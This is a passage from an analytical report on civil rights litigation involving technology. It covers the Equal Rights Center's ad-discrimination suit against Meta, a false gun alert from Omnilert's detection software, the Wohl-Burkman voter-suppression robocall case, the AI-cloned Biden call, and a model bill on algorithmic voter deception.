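- Meta argued that ERC had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams called the discrimination claim "archetypal" and found that ERC had tied a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a specific disparity.
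- Meta argued that ERC had identified no misrepresentation and that its statements were not misleading as a matter of law. Williams listed three alleged misrepresentations and said that D.C. law doesn't require anyone to have actually been misled. Her second point is a weaker answer, since Meta was disputing whether its statements could mislead at all.
- Meta argued that Section 230 protects it because advertisers, not Meta, supply the advertisements. Williams held that the immunity covers only harms that originate in other people's content, and that the alleged harm here originates in Meta's steering.

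Meta could do better on Section 230 in a higher court. Williams relied on another D.C. trial judge's reading of the statute, which neither side had asked her to reject. D.C.'s highest court has not ruled on the question. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook even when its algorithms recommended terrorist content to users, because arranging content is part of what a publisher does.

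The order does not establish that Meta discriminated against anyone, because at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a violation, even if success looks very unlikely. In the Lawyers' Committee's *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed* (2025), Frazier welcomed the ruling but presented the steering only as something ERC "argues". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing, and no ruling on the merits appears to have followed by December 2026.

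### How much the case could change

In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a Brookings Institution article, Brody (2025) argued that other states should copy the combination of civil rights and consumer protection law. He disclosed that he had led the team that developed the case. He pointed out that lawyers used consumer protection law against segregation long before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and that the Supreme Court applied such a law to railway dining cars in *Henderson v. United States* (1950). The railway had said that few Black passengers wanted to dine. The Court replied that average demand does not justify refusing a seat to a particular passenger. Brody thinks the same reasoning defeats Meta's defence that it shows people what is relevant to them. He also sees unfair trade practice claims as a fallback if courts weaken disparate impact law.

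But the railway turned away a passenger who had asked for a seat, whereas Meta doesn't stop a Black user from looking up Colorado State. Most people in a target audience will also never see a given advertisement. Meta's software makes predictions about individuals from many signals, and if a white user with the same history would have seen the same advertisements, Meta has a decent answer to the claim of disparate treatment, though not to the claim of disparate impact. Only Meta has the evidence needed to determine what that white user would have seen.

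The remedy is awkward too, because someone who objects to treating users by race could also object to the Variance Reduction System. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the system slows delivery to an overrepresented group or speeds it up to an underrepresented one. It does not explicitly use demographic traits when it bids, but if it works, the effect is the same as if it did. Still, Meta already runs the system for jobs, housing and credit, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that other advertisers can choose to have it applied to their campaigns, so Meta could hardly say that correcting college advertisements is impossible.

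### The First Amendment objection

Williams overcame Section 230 by treating ad delivery as Meta's own act. Meta could then argue that the First Amendment protects ad delivery, because a company's own choices about what to show people may be speech. Meta does not seem to have raised this defence in its motion, but it could do so later.

The Supreme Court considered the question in two cases brought by NetChoice, a trade association to which Meta belongs. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to limit how large platforms remove or demote users' posts. The Lawyers' Committee filed a brief supporting neither party. The state laws could have stopped platforms from removing racist abuse, while a ruling that everything a platform does with content is speech could have given companies a constitutional defense against civil rights suits.

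In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority said that a platform is engaged in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Meta describes ad delivery as a search for whatever each user will find relevant, which sounds similar to such a feed. To claim full protection, Meta might have to say that it was making editorial judgments about which users should see which colleges, and that could hurt its case with a jury.

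Two earlier Supreme Court rulings support opposite sides. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court let a city forbid a newspaper from printing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The closest modern equivalent is a platform sorting advertisements by race. But those columns helped employers discriminate illegally, whereas a college that advertises to everyone is doing nothing wrong. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodation law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Delivering someone else's finished advertisement involves much less expression than designing a website, so ERC probably has the stronger argument on this point.

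### *Allen v. Omnilert*

The newest case concerns a false alarm from gun-detection software. On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. The school's cameras used software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. According to the Lawyers' Committee (2026), the software flagged the chip bag as a gun with 90 percent probability.

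The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* summarises what the teenagers allege happened next. Omnilert's human reviewers missed the mistake and passed the alert on. Within two minutes, school and police officials saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether it was still active, and the officer forwarded it to the county police. Police arrived with their guns drawn, made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

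The Lawyers' Committee sued on behalf of the teenagers on 17 November 2026 in the county's circuit court. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials. The teenagers claim that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials had no adequate procedures for false alerts and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such software until proper procedures exist. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim in the complaint that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students".

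The defendants have probably not yet filed formal answers. In 2025 Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that its process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent said the software had worked as it should by prompting people to look. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system in which company staff screen alerts and school officials decide whether to involve the police. Omnilert could therefore argue that the harm came from what people did after the alert was cancelled. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland advocacy group that condemned the incident, said that the district's safety department followed protocol by not calling the police and that the principal then acted independently. That account would help Omnilert more than it would help the county.

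The case fits a theory of discrimination only loosely. The Lawyers' Committee's summary lists no discrimination claim, and the software scans for objects rather than identifying people. A disparate impact claim would need evidence that false alerts, or armed responses to them, fall more heavily on Black students. The initiative could also use its argument that a tool does harm when it makes a discriminatory system more efficient. According to the Public Justice Center, Black students make up 39 percent of the district's enrolment but receive 62 percent of its suspensions, so it is plausible that a false alarm is more dangerous for them. But the suspension figures are not evidence of how police respond to gun alerts.

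Negligence suits the facts better, and a white student could bring the same claim. Omnilert already faces a suit over the opposite error. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Gun Detection on Trial* reports that a survivor of a Nashville school shooting sued in May 2026 because the software never spotted the gunman, who Omnilert says was too far from the cameras. A detector made more sensitive to catch such a gun will generally also flag more harmless objects, such as bags of chips, so the procedures for checking and cancelling alerts become more important.

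### Why the strategy now depends on state law

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing the kind of claim ERC is making. In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money.

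Its supporters argue that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An employer who can be sued over a statistical gap has a reason to track the race of everyone he hires and adjust the numbers, even if his rules are fair. Justice Antonin Scalia made a version of this argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), warning that such laws would eventually conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The argument has some force against an algorithm that a company tunes until it produces the racial proportions the company wants. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing by five votes to four, but it cautioned that court orders imposing racial targets could raise constitutional problems.

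Fourteen Democratic state attorneys general replied in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They stressed that a gap in outcomes is unlawful only if it is unjustified, and that looking at results can expose disguised intentional discrimination. They also said, correctly, that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. A company that obeys the executive order can still lose under state law. But the guidance can't settle the constitutional question, which federal judges will decide.

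Congress could still preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. None of the three frontier AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

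Older civil rights statutes may survive preemption better than new AI laws. The 2025 ban would have spared laws that treat AI like any other technology, as the D.C. Human Rights Act does. But few states have everything ERC relied on in D.C. For example, California's main public accommodation law covers online businesses, but outside disability cases it generally requires proof of intentional discrimination. And because D.C. is not a state, Congress can repeal its laws directly.

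## Using civil rights law against online voter suppression

The initiative's clearest court victory came in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, a case about robocalls (automated calls that play a recording). The victory rests on the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871.

Cases like this tend to begin with reports from voters. The Lawyers' Committee convenes Election Protection, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that runs the 866-OUR-VOTE hotline. Volunteer lawyers help voters who run into problems, and the coalition passes some reports to election officials, law enforcement or social media companies, according to *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023). The initiative's staff also watch for online voter suppression and report it to the platform or to an agency such as the FCC. When they think a lawsuit is necessary, they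 bring it with the Lawyers' Committee's Voting Rights Project.

### The robocalls of August 2020

Before the 2020 election, voters complained to the hotline about a recording. A woman calling herself Tamika Taylor, from a "civil rights organization", said that voting by mail would put people's details in a public database. She said police would use it to track down old warrants, credit card companies would use it to collect debts, and federal health officials wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. She told listeners not to be "finessed into giving your private information to the man".

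Jack Burkman, a Washington lobbyist, and Jacob Wohl, a political operative, were behind the calls. They defended the message on the grounds that voter records are public. Judge Marrero (2020) answered in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl* that those records come from registering to vote, so voting by mail does not expose anyone further. He also found no credible evidence that police, debt collectors or health officials used the records as claimed in the recording.

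The two men's emails show that they targeted Black voters. Marrero's 2023 ruling, published by FindLaw as *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl*, quotes Wohl's proposal to send the recording to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Wohl had hired a Black voice actress through Craigslist. News outlets had mistakenly used the name Tamika Taylor for the mother of Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police shot dead in Louisville that year. On 26 August a California company sent the recording to 85,307 numbers in places such as Detroit, Cleveland and Chicago. The company charged $1,000 and the actress received about $250, so each call cost roughly one and a half cents. Hours later Burkman wrote that he loved the calls and was "getting angry black call backs".

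The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a nonprofit that encourages Black people to vote, had been running a census call centre in Detroit. It diverted $10,000 to $20,000 worth of staff time and technology to correcting the lies. Gene Steinberg, a New York voter with an old nonviolent conviction, gave up his plan to vote by mail and went to the polls during the pandemic. He later asked officials to take him off the voter roll.

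### The lawsuit

The Lawyers' Committee and the law firm Orrick sued on behalf of the coalition and eight voters on 16 October 2020, under the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone, including private citizens, from intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to do so. The Ku Klux Klan Act forbids conspiracies to use force, intimidation or threats to stop voters from supporting candidates in federal elections. Neither claim required proof of a racial motive, which helped because all eight voters were white. The voters also didn't have to show that the calls had kept them from voting.

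On 28 October, six days before the election, Marrero issued a restraining order. He described the calls as "electoral terror" and told the men to call every recipient again with the court's findings. But a bail condition in their Michigan criminal case barred them from sending robocalls before 4 November. The Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023) records that on 30 October Marrero still could not tell whether they had obeyed him. The Washington Times (2020) reported in December that they had complied, but any correction reached voters two months after the original calls.

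New York's attorney general joined the suit in 2021. On 8 March 2023 Marrero ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim without a trial, leaving only the remedies to a jury.

The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence, and a more careful culprit would be much harder to sue. The recording named both men, the caller ID showed Burkman's phone number, and they admitted in court that they had arranged the calls.

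### The free speech defence

Burkman and Wohl argued that they were giving opinions on a controversial subject, and that the First Amendment protected them even if those opinions were wrong. Marrero answered mainly that the calls were "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect. He asked how a reasonable listener would understand the message, and held that a threat of arrest or debt collection counts even without a threat of violence.

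He also held that the law could forbid the calls even if they weren't true threats, because the claims were false, easy to check and harmful to the right to vote. He thought lies about how an election works deserve less protection than arguments about what is on the ballot.

The true-threat argument is the weaker of the two. Someone who says the police will come for you is not normally threatening to do anything himself. In *People v Burkman* (2024), a criminal case over the same recording, a Michigan Supreme Court majority held that a true threat must involve physical violence by the speaker or someone the speaker controls. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan* (2023) had urged the court to reject the true-threat theory, though it supported continuing the prosecution. Lawyers still disagree about this. Georgetown Law's *True Threats Guidance* (2024),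 published a month after the Michigan decision, treats robocalls that threaten voters with legal or economic harm as unprotected.

The US Supreme Court has since made the true-threat argument harder. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), decided three months after Marrero's ruling, it held that a speaker must have at least recklessly ignored the risk that people would take the words as a threat. Marrero had held that section 11(b) requires no intent. The emails would probably have met the new test, but most plaintiffs won't have such evidence.

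The argument based on falsehood looks stronger. The Michigan court allowed the state to punish intentionally false speech about voting requirements or procedures if the speaker is trying to deter or influence a vote. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who is often sceptical of speech restrictions, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amicus Brief Related to the Mackey "Vote-by-Text" Meme Prosecution* that the First Amendment likely allows narrow bans on knowing lies about election procedures.

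When the case returned to Michigan's Court of Appeals, the judges disagreed about whether the robocall was about voting procedures. Two of the three let the charges stand, but Redford (2024) dissented, reasoning that the recording concerned the consequences of voting. The majority has the better argument, since what officials do with a mail voter's details is part of how mail voting works.

Volokh was writing about Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted memes telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Marrero had relied on the trial judge's reasoning in Mackey's case. In July 2025 the Second Circuit Court of Appeals threw out Mackey's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. It did not reject the reasoning about speech that Marrero had borrowed. But a person who spreads lies without working with others or threatening anyone may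 fall outside both laws that the Lawyers' Committee used.

### What the two men have paid

| Who brought the case | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio prosecutors | Guilty pleas to telecommunications fraud, October 2022 | Included 500 hours registering voters |
| FCC | Fine, June 2023 | $5,134,500 |
| The coalition, eight voters and New York's attorney general | Consent decree, April 2024 | $1 million, rising to $1.25 million on default |
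| Michigan's attorney general | No-contest pleas, August 2025 | One year's probation |

Reports differ on how much the consent decree requires the men to pay. Appiah (2024), in *Conservative operatives ordered to pay $1.25 million for robocalls targeting Black voters*, described a $1 million judgment, to be shared among the attorney general's office, the coalition and the people harmed. Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* put the amount due at $393,000, rising to as much as $1.25 million if the men missed payments. Paying the smaller sum on time probably satisfies the larger judgment. Neither the Lawyers' Committee nor the attorney general appears to have published how much the men have paid.

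The FCC (2023) acted on a report from the Lawyers' Committee and fined the men $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls made to mobile phones without the owners' consent. The calls would have broken the same rule even if the recording had been true, so enforcing the rule avoids the free speech problem. However, the rule does not apply to false statements on a website.

The FCC gave the men 30 days to pay, and there is no public sign that they did. Collecting from someone who refuses is slow. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose such fines but required the option of a jury trial before the government can enforce payment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). The Justice Department would have to bring that case. The FCC also fined the neo-Nazi robocaller less than the nearly $13 million that the Lawyers'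 Committee cites. It proposed that amount in 2020 but imposed about $9.9 million the following January.

### Hewitt's forecast for AI

In November 2023 Hewitt told a Senate forum that the methods of 2020 already looked primitive. He said the case showed that it is cheap to target Black voters and to produce deceptive messages, and that liars can exploit people's distrust.

He predicted that people like Burkman and Wohl would stop targeting by postcode and instead buy lists of individual Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person, which they could then refine with machine learning. That price came from a 2013 article and is several times what each robocall cost. In segregated cities, a postcode is already a good guide to race, so a cheap campaign has little need for AI to target Black voters.

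His warning about production came true within weeks. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to clone the voice. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

New Hampshire's attorney general prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The FCC fined him $6 million for disguising the source of the calls, and Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters and individual voters sued separately, relying partly on section 11(b).

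The clone cost only about $100 less than the actress in 2020, but it had the advantage of sounding like the president. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the AI-made election content they examined from around the world was not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that most of the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US election, though they had little data on how it affected voters.

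Those findings are evidence against Hewitt's picture of a "perfect storm", at least for 2024. They are weaker evidence against his worry about Black voters, because a few thousand frightened people in Detroit would hardly show up in a national result. Section 11(b) also forbids attempts to intimidate voters, whether or not they work. AI tools have improved enormously since 2024, and it is too soon after the November 2026 midterms to know how much difference that made.

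Hewitt predicted that people would dismiss inconvenient truths as fake. Donald Trump did this in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was made with AI.

### Section 103 of the model bill

A month after Hewitt spoke, the initiative's lawyers had a remedy ready in Section 103 of the Online Civil Rights Act, which would forbid developers and deployers to use an algorithm to intentionally deprive or defraud anyone of the right to vote. It would cover intentional deception about when, where and how to vote, who is eligible, how officials count ballots and whom a person has endorsed. It would also cover intentional deception or threats meant to deter people from voting, supporting a candidate or working at the polls. A violation would not require a conspiracy, and deception could be illegal even if it intimidated no one.

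The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes. If a county's chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a polling station by mistake, the county has not broken section 103. Without that limit, a company might stop its chatbot from answering questions about voting, and voters would lose a useful source of information. The Michigan court and Volokh also thought that a ban on false election statements should cover only deliberate ones.

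The drawback is having to prove intent. Burkman and Wohl made that easy by writing down their plans. Kramer could say that he meant to warn the public, and a developer whose model writes a deceptive script can say that it did not know what the customer was planning.

The section is also too narrow. Like the rest of the bill, it applies only to complex software, so it probably would not have covered the 2020 robocalls, which used a human voice and an ordinary dialling service. It also exempts individuals acting non-commercially, which could let off someone like Mackey. The ban on deceiving people out of "supporting or advocating for a candidate", however, is too broad, because it could reach an ordinary campaign lie, such as an AI-written advertisement that misstates a senator's voting record. Federal appeals courts have struck down state laws against false campaign statements, and this clause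 would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

### Pressure on platforms

Much of what the initiative objects to online is legal, so it also asks companies to remove content voluntarily. In November 2019 the Lawyers' Committee sent Mark Zuckerberg an open letter warning that Facebook could be legally liable for civil rights violations. In February 2021 it urged the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, to make the company's ban on Trump permanent. The committee said his attacks on the election had made anyone who disagreed with him, especially Black Americans, a target for hate.

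The free speech objection to a permanent ban is serious. Trump had just won more than 74 million votes and might run again, and a ban would have let one company decide whether its users could hear him on its platform. Companies can also make mistakes, and a rule broad enough to cover Trump's false claims about the election could also apply to an activist who wrongly accuses officials of closing polling stations to keep Black people from voting.

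The initiative replies that hate suppresses speech too, by intimidating its targets into silence. This is persuasive about the threats against Taylor Dumpson at American University, but less so about a politician's false statements to the whole country, which opponents can answer. The Lawyers' Committee drew a similar line in a 2021 Supreme Court case about a cheerleader who swore on social media, arguing that schools should rarely punish what students say off campus but should still be able to stop harassment and bullying.

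The initiative has little power to compel platforms to act, since Section 230 and the First Amendment protect most of their decisions about what to leave up. The Oversight Board upheld Trump's suspension in May 2021 but criticised Facebook for leaving it indefinite. The company then limited the suspension to two years and reinstated him in early 2023, a few months after Twitter did. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Hewitt had told the Senate that YouTube should not readmit people who deny election results, but in September 2025 YouTube said it would give creators it had banned for election misinformation a way to return.
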